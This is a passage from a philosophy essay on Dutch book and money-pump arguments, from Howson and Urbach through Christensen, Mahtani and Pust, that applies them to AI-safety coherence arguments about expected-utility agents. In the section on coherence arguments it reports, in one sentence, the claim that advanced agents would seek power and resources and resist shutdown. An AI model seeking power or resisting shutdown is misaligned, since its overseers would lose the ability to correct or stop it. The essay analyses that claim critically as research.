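Howson could reply that odds are fair relative to what someone knows. In 1993 he described a credence as a person's idea of the fair quotient relative to her information, and ordinary bets require something like this. In Mahtani's example, Betty pays 50p for a £1 bet that a fair coin landed heads. The coin has already landed tails, but Betty can't see it, and we would still call her price fair. By that standard, though, 0.5 also looks fair for Goldbach's conjecture. To keep the axiom that logical truths have probability 1, Howson has to count everything that follows logically from a person's information as part of that information, including what she has not noticed, so the fair quotient is no longer the one she would name.

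Charles Chihara, who with Ralph Kennedy had raised the forced-betting problem, objected that Howson and Urbach's theory presupposes logical omniscience. Howson replied in 1997 that it does so no more than deductive logic does. This is a good defence of the axioms as a standard of consistency, but it does not answer Vineberg's objection. In her example, someone has a credence of 0.5 and knows that the fair quotient is either 0 or 1, but Howson and Urbach need the credence and the fair quotient to be equal.

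Howson and Urbach's reading also risks a regress. The bettor's judgment that 30 cents is the fair price for a bet on Ann is itself a belief. If it is a full belief, one she simply holds to be true, then Howson and Urbach have explained degrees of belief by appeal to a kind of belief that has no degrees, which some philosophers find unsatisfactory. If she is only 90% sure that 30 cents is fair, then her 0.9 must be the quotient she judges fair for a bet on whether 30 cents is fair, and that judgment will have a degree too. The regress is less serious if judging odds fair is more like finding a colour pleasant than like believing a proposition, but then her judgments could not be true or false, which would weaken the analogy with contradictory beliefs.

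David Christensen tried to keep the argument while loosening this connection. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), he proposed that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair. A credence of two thirds sanctions odds of 2 to 1, so other things being equal, a person with that credence should regard putting up $200 against $100 as fair. She may still refuse the bet because she dislikes risk, and she need not have thought about odds at all. He added that a set of odds is defective if anyone can see, without knowing how the world is, that it allows a sure loss, and that if one person's beliefs sanction all the odds in such a set, those beliefs are defective.

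Christensen argued against the view, which he found in Ramsey and de Finetti, that credences are defined by preferences. The laws of probability are interesting as norms only if people can break them, for instance by being more confident of *P* than of "*P* or *Q*". So someone can believe *P* strongly without having the belief in "*P* or *Q*" that ought to go with it, and Christensen saw no reason why she could not also lack the preference that ought to go with it. The same reasoning counts against defining credences by judgments of fairness. He also imagined people who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them thinks *P* more likely than "*P* or *Q*", she has still made a mistake, and it would be strained to say that the mistake lies in how she would bet if she came to have preferences.

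Maher answered that this version begs the question against people who reject the probability axioms on principle. Some hold that when evidence is thin, a person may have a credence of 0.3 that Ann will win and 0.3 that she will not, leaving the rest uncommitted. Weighted by these credences, the gains and losses from buying a $1 bet on Ann for 30 cents come to 0.3 × 70 − 0.3 × 30, or 12 cents. The bet breaks even at a price of 50 cents, so a credence of 0.3 does not make 0.3 a fair betting quotient. The usual calculation gives 0.3 only because it assumes that the person's credence in Ann's losing is 0.7. Brian Hedden calls this assumption Negation Coherence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is a significant part of what probabilists want to prove.

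Christensen had anticipated some of this. He thought a person could see the connection between credences and odds without knowing probability theory, so the intuition need not come from the axioms. He did not claim to have a conclusive proof, or that incoherence is inconsistency in a sense we already understood. These modest claims make his position easier to defend than Howson's, but someone who lacks the intuition has no reason to accept it.

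His version also needs the additivity assumption, because beliefs may sanction two bets separately without sanctioning both together. In 2001, in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, Christensen stressed that Dutch book arguments, like representation theorems, depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, which are not clearly a matter for the theory of knowledge. In 2004 he restricted the premise about bets to "simple agents", who value only money and value each dollar equally, so that the values of bets do add up for them. He reasoned that if a simple agent's incoherent credences are defective, the same credences are defective in anyone.

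Vineberg rejects that last step. The simple agent's credences sanction a losing set only in combination with how she values money, so the defect may lie in the combination, and the same credences might be harmless in someone with other values. Christensen's best defence is that valuing each dollar equally is not irrational, which makes the credences the obvious place to look for the defect. But two things can be unobjectionable separately and still conflict, as the bettor says of her three bets, so he can't assume that either one is at fault.

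Mahtani keeps the link between credences and fair bets. On her test, which is adapted from logic, an agent is incoherent if their bets lose money under every interpretation of the words. "All pencils are fish" is false but consistent, because its words could have meant that all cats are mammals. "All pencils are fish" and "there is a pencil that is not a fish" are inconsistent whatever "pencil" and "fish" mean. In the same way, Alan's two bets cost him £1.10 and pay back £1 whatever "whale" and "mammal" mean, so he is incoherent.

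The change matters for people who are unsure of their own credences. Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but only 0.8 that her credence is 0.75. A bookie who knows her credences can pay her 80p for a bet on which she owes £1 if her credence is 0.75. She accepts it as fair and loses 20p. Given her credences she couldn't have won, so on the usual understanding she is incoherent merely for being unsure of her own credence. On Mahtani's test she is not incoherent, because if "credence" had meant half of what it does mean, the sentence "Charlotte's credence is 0.75" would have been false and she would have kept the 80p.

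Pust (2021), in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, argues that the test misses some incoherent credences. Someone might have a credence of 0.4 that Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cy, but only 0.2 that Ann is taller than Cy. This is as clearly incoherent as Alan's state of mind, but the incoherence depends on what "taller than" means. If the phrase meant "standing next to", the first claim could be true and the second false, so bets that exploit these credences would not lose under every interpretation.

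Mahtani could count more words as logical, but Pust thinks this would bring back the problem with Charlotte. Logics exist for credence and for words such as "my" and "now". If those words keep their meanings, a bookie can recognize a claim about the person's own current credence from its form alone, and Charlotte loses again. The book against people who violate Reflection would also return, since Mahtani dismissed both books in the same way.

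Pust suggests that a Dutch book reveals a failure of rationality that someone could detect with no empirical information beyond the person's credences. This covers both the three runners' heights and Alan's whales, and the book against Charlotte still counts as revealing such a failure. But it also turns the argument back into a claim about what rational people must believe, and Howson said in 2007 that he did not offer his theory as one.

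## What the argument lends to coherence arguments for expected-utility agents

Howson stopped short of saying that a rational person must have coherent credences. Writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have used Dutch books to support a much stronger claim, that any sufficiently capable agent will act as though it maximizes expected utility. Philosophers and AI researchers call these coherence arguments. They usually combine Dutch books with money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that leave it with less than it started with. Howson and Urbach were writing about scientific reasoning, so applying their reading to coherence arguments is an inference from their work.

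### Two claims in one argument

The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom, and pays a penny for pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap to onion and another to mushroom, which leaves him with his original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the first slice would have been strictly better. Yudkowsky holds that many theorems point to the conclusion that if an agent avoids dominated strategies, we can view it as having consistent utilities and weighting them by probabilities.

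The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) sets out the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* to attack it. The first premise is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue such strategies. The conclusion is that we will be able to represent them as maximizing expected utility. People who argue this way often add that such agents are likely to seek power and resources and to resist being shut down.

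Thornley points out that philosophers outside AI safety use money pumps to show what rationality requires, while writers on AI use them to predict what advanced systems will be like. Either claim could be true without the other, since rationality may require a rule that no real agent follows, and a trait may spread among AI systems because it is useful, even if lacking it is not irrational.

### What rational agents ought to do

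Howson and Urbach's reading can support part of the claim about rationality. Yudkowsky describes an agent that gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. The agent is offered a gamble that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails. It values the gamble at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 1.04 apples, so it gives up one apple for it. For Yudkowsky, the fault is that the agent is sure to lose a fifth of an apple. On the consistency reading, the agent is at fault even if it never trades, because a fair betting quotient of 0.6 for heads implies one of 0.4 for tails, and the agent assigns 0.7.

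The consistency reading also covers the rule that links conditional credences to ordinary ones. Suppose an agent's credence is 0.6 that it will rain and 0.7 that Ann will win given rain. Its credence that it will rain and Ann will win should then be 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. If the agent says 0.2 instead, Yudkowsky's recipe is to sell it ten $1 bets on rain and ten on Ann winning given rain, and to buy from it ten on rain and Ann winning. The agent loses $4 if the day is dry and $1 if it is wet, whether or not Ann wins. Howson could accept this as a proof of inconsistency because the agent holds all three prices fair at the same moment. But the rule doesn't settle what the agent should believe once it has rained. An agent that carries out plans over months needs to know that, and Howson denied that consistency supplies the answer.

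A bigger gap is that Dutch book arguments constrain credences but not preferences, as Thornley points out. Someone with circular preferences among pizzas may have perfectly coherent credences, but he is not an expected-utility agent. So Howson and Urbach support at most the half of the claim that concerns probability, and only if fairness is additive and credences are judgments of fair odds. Even then, they support only a standard of consistency, and a further premise is needed to make it a requirement of rationality.

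### What AI systems will do

A prediction that AI systems will be expected-utility agents needs a cause that would make them so. Engineers, training or the system itself must remove exploitable behaviour because it leads to losses. Howson and Urbach's argument doesn't supply this cause, because they made the bets hypothetical to protect it from the pragmatic objections, and hypothetical losses don't lead anyone or anything to remove the behaviour.

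Suppose an AI system bets on the race with the same credences as the bettor, but keeps a list of its bets and refuses any that would complete a sure loss. It sells the bets on Ann and Bea for 30 cents each, then declines to buy the bet on the pair. It will gain 60 cents if Cy wins and lose 40 if he doesn't, so it faces no certain loss. If it had refused the first two bets as well, it would have lost nothing. On Howson and Urbach's view the system is inconsistent in both cases, but training that rewards profit has no sure loss to correct in either.

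The system may still lose money because its credences are inaccurate. If the runners are evenly matched, selling those two bets at 30 cents each loses between 6 and 7 cents on average. An agent with the coherent credences 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would sell the same bets at the same prices and lose just as much. Since the frequencies with which runners win obey the probability axioms, training for accuracy should also push credences towards coherence, at least on questions where the system gets feedback. That seems a better reason to expect coherent credences in capable AI than the threat of a Dutch book, and it does not depend on Howson and Urbach's argument.

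In some settings, traders really can exploit an incoherent agent. Skyrms describes a bookie who will trade any quantity of contracts on a horse race. The bookie prices contracts on Stewball and on Molly at one ounce of gold each, and a contract on either of them winning at four. A customer with two ounces can buy the two single contracts and sell the third for four ounces, and the payouts on the first two cover what she owes on the third. She can then repeat the trade with four ounces, and after ten rounds her two ounces have become 2,048. An AI system that posted prices like these in an open market would soon run out of money. But Skyrms also notes that a bookie who expects a customer to trade in the wrong direction would do well to post incoherent odds. The strength of the pressure to be coherent therefore depends on who is trading, although the mathematics of Dutch books is the same in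 either case.

Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and he expects a powerful AI to look coherent to humans because they could not spot its remaining mistakes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that pressure towards coherence applies only to things whose choices could thwart their own preferences.

It also makes a more damaging point, which it credits to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent might have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Even the man who pays to go round in a circle might value doing so. So predicting that AI will be coherent tells us very little about what it will do. Howson accepted that consistency constrains credences almost as little, but he wasn't trying to predict anyone's behaviour.

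Gustafsson (2022) answers this in *Money-Pump Arguments* by counting two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. On that rule, a pizza reached by a roundabout route is probably the same outcome as a pizza reached directly. The answer works for a theory of rational preference, but it assumes a view about what is worth caring about. An AI system might not share that view, so the answer gives less support to the prediction.

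### Ramsey's test and the same bet under two descriptions

Coherence arguments would benefit more from a consistency reading that covered preferences than from one confined to credences. Ramsey had something like this in mind. Just before he mentioned the cunning bettor, he remarked that people whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how their options were described, which he thought absurd. He called such beliefs inconsistent because they violated the laws of preference between options.

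Skyrms built on this remark by treating the cunning bettor as a dramatic device and the Dutch book as a symptom of a deeper fault, which is valuing the same arrangement differently under two descriptions. The bettor in the race seems to value a bet on "Ann or Bea" at 60 cents when it is offered as two separate bets and at 70 cents when it is offered as one. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different choice-guiding evaluations at the same time.

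Armendt says this inconsistency is a flaw in someone's judgments even if she might sensibly put up with it for a large enough reward. He does not rest his argument on the advice to avoid losses, and in this he is close to Howson and Urbach. But his evaluations guide choice, which their judgments of fairness need not do, so his version is easier to apply to an agent that acts. One could test an AI system for the inconsistency by asking it to price the two bets together and then the single bet. Different answers would reveal a divided mind even if nobody could ever profit from them.

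Howson objected that evaluating an option in the same way under every description does not make a person's evaluations additive. Armendt sets out the gap himself. Write *V* for the value a person puts on a bet. The third probability axiom needs two equalities:

*V*(Ann) + *V*(Bea) = *V*(both bets together) = *V*("Ann or Bea")

Ramsey's principle requires only that a bettor give the same arrangement the same value however it is described. It doesn't require the value of two bets together to equal the sum of their separate values. She can value bets on two mutually exclusive outcomes at 30 cents each, but value the two bets together at 70 cents, and a single bet that pays if either outcome occurs at 70 cents as well. She then satisfies the principle, but her credences are still incoherent.

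Armendt replies that the usual reasons for denying the first equality conflict with an earlier assumption of the argument. Suppose someone would risk a dollar on a die landing 5, or a dollar on its landing 6, but refuses to risk both because losing two dollars would be more than twice as bad as losing one. For the same reason, she should refuse to double her stake on a single bet, which violates the assumption that her betting quotient stays the same whatever the stake. This reply covers people who value the package at less than the sum of its parts, but the bettor in the race values it at more, and Armendt concedes that no earlier assumption rules that out. He thinks such cases are less common and harder to motivate, which is a fair defence of the argument as an illustration but doesn't show that she contradicts herself.

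Skyrms tries to close the gap by measuring payoffs in utility and assuming that people can substitute equals for equals. If the bet on Ann is worth 30 units to the bettor, she should be able to replace it in any package with a sure 30 units without changing the package's worth. Replacing both single bets gives her a sure 60 units, so the bet on the pair must be worth 60. Skyrms found it hard to see how a critic could attack this. But the substitution rule, though very plausible, is additivity in another form, so a bettor who thinks that two bets are worth more together than apart will deny that she can replace them one at a time.

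### What a representation theorem adds

Skyrms thought that anyone who pressed these doubts would have to question utility theory too, because tracing the Dutch book argument to its foundations leads to a representation theorem. Such a theorem derives expected utility from axioms about an agent's preferences among gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given in their version, while Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage derived them from the preferences as well.

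Preferences can yield numbers once the best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If an agent is indifferent between a week in Rome and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst, then Rome has a utility of 0.7. Because expected utilities are additive, values measured this way have the additivity across bets that the Dutch book argument lacked.

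The additivity comes from the axioms, though. Armendt names Savage's sure-thing principle, the assumptions behind Ramsey's definition of degrees of belief, and an axiom of Richard Jeffrey's called Impartiality, which Jeffrey said "is there because we need it". Someone who rejects additivity will reject these too. She can also ask why the probability function the theorem produces measures what the agent believes, which the theorem does not establish. Armendt thinks the Dutch book argument helps here because bets make the link between belief and choice easy to see, and he concludes that the two arguments support each other.

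None of this shows that an agent who violates the axioms loses anything. Thornley's title comes from this observation. He went through the results cited as coherence theorems and found that the representation theorems don't involve dominated strategies. Yudkowsky had described the real argument as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, by which a policy for acting on observations escapes domination only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution. But Thornley replies that this theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. So the case for expected utility depends on whether something is wrong with violating each axiom.

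### Transitivity

If an agent likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, transitivity requires it to like *A* at least as much as *C*. Circular preferences break this rule. One could call them contradictory by treating each preference as a judgment that one thing is better than another. If "better than" works like "taller than", the pizza lover's three judgments cannot all be true. This is the closest a theory of preference gets to Howson and Urbach's argument, but it requires preferences to be judgments that can be true or false, and a taste for onions doesn't look like one. The three preferences also pass Ramsey's test, because they concern three different pairs of pizzas.

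The alternative is to point to a loss. Gustafsson describes a new professor choosing among three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant for the prestige, but assistant to full for the money. The dean charges him $20 for each of three swaps, which leave him with his original contract and $60 less.

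A professor who knew what was coming could stop after the first swap, so Gustafsson changes the order of the offers. The professor holds the full professorship. The dean first offers to let him keep it for $20 and end the matter there. If he refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. The professor reasons backwards:

- At the last offer he would take the assistant post, because he prefers it to the full professorship.
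- At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate.
- At the first offer he is therefore choosing between associate and full professor less $20, and he pays.

Refusing all three offers would have left him with the full professorship for free.

Howson's complaint about Dutch books over time does not apply to the professor, who has all three preferences throughout, whereas the bettor in the rain held her two prices on different days. The sequence of offers only turns the professor's preferences into a loss. But that loss still isn't a contradiction. Frederic Schick objected that money pumps, like Dutch books, assume that the values of separate deals can be added together, and a person may find each swap acceptable without finding the series acceptable.

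Familiar money pumps also cover only part of the transitivity axiom. Someone may be indifferent between *A* and *B*, and between *B* and *C*, yet prefer *A* to *C*, which is intransitive but not circular. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, explains that an earlier argument by Gustafsson covers such cases by replacing the three options with lotteries and applying a dominance principle, which is one more assumption to defend.

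### Completeness

An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between the two would take the egg if it came with an extra dollar. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

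A gap in an agent's preferences is the absence of a judgment, so it can't contradict anything. Howson treated credences the same way. He limited his argument to people with exact credences and did not accuse people without them of inconsistency. Extending his reading to preferences would therefore not support completeness.

The money pump is weaker here too. Suppose the woman owns the egg. She might swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg less a dollar, since neither swap goes against her preferences. But she doesn't have to make the second swap. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she can foresee the offers and her strict preferences are transitive, this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness without making her act against a preference. The list of past bets plays the same role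 for the AI system in the race.

Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. He assumes that the rational status of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, so the egg is a sunk cost once she has given it up. On that assumption, he constructs a longer series of offers in which a cautious agent with a preferential gap must pay for something she could have kept for free. It is disputed whether rationality requires people to ignore options they have turned down. He may be right that it does, but this hardly matters for the prediction about AI. A system loses no money by remembering what it turned down, so training would put no pressure on it to lose either the memory or the gap. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson assumes completeness in his arguments for the other axioms, so much of his case fails if his argument for completeness fails.

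### Independence

If an agent prefers one gamble to another, independence requires it to keep that preference when both gambles are mixed in the same proportion with a third prospect. Many people break this rule in a problem named after the economist Maurice Allais. In Yudkowsky's version, they prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be more than 0.9 times that of $5 million and the second requires it to be less, so no utility function fits both.

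These people may have perfect credences, since the experimenter has told them the odds, and they don't contradict themselves about any one gamble. Their two preferences conflict only with the formula for expected utility, which is what is in question.

Yudkowsky instead gives an example of a sure loss. A player gets nothing if a coin lands heads. On tails, she gets a certain $1 million if a switch is set to *A*, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is set to *B*. The switch starts at *A*. Before the toss, she is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. She prefers the second, so she pays a penny to move the switch to *B*. If the coin lands tails, she is choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. She now prefers the certain million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. However the coin lands, she would have been at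 least a penny better off leaving the switch alone.

A player who foresees the second payment can refuse to make the first, though she then keeps a gamble she currently likes less. If she does pay twice, her ranking has changed because the coin has landed. Armendt calls this kind of fault "change-of-mind inconsistency", but Howson did not regard a change of mind about credences as an inconsistency, and by the same reasoning the player would not seem inconsistent either. Even before the toss she knows which setting she will want if it lands tails, but this contradicts her present choice of *B* only if what she would want after tails must determine what she wants now, and anyone who accepts that has already accepted most of what independence requires.
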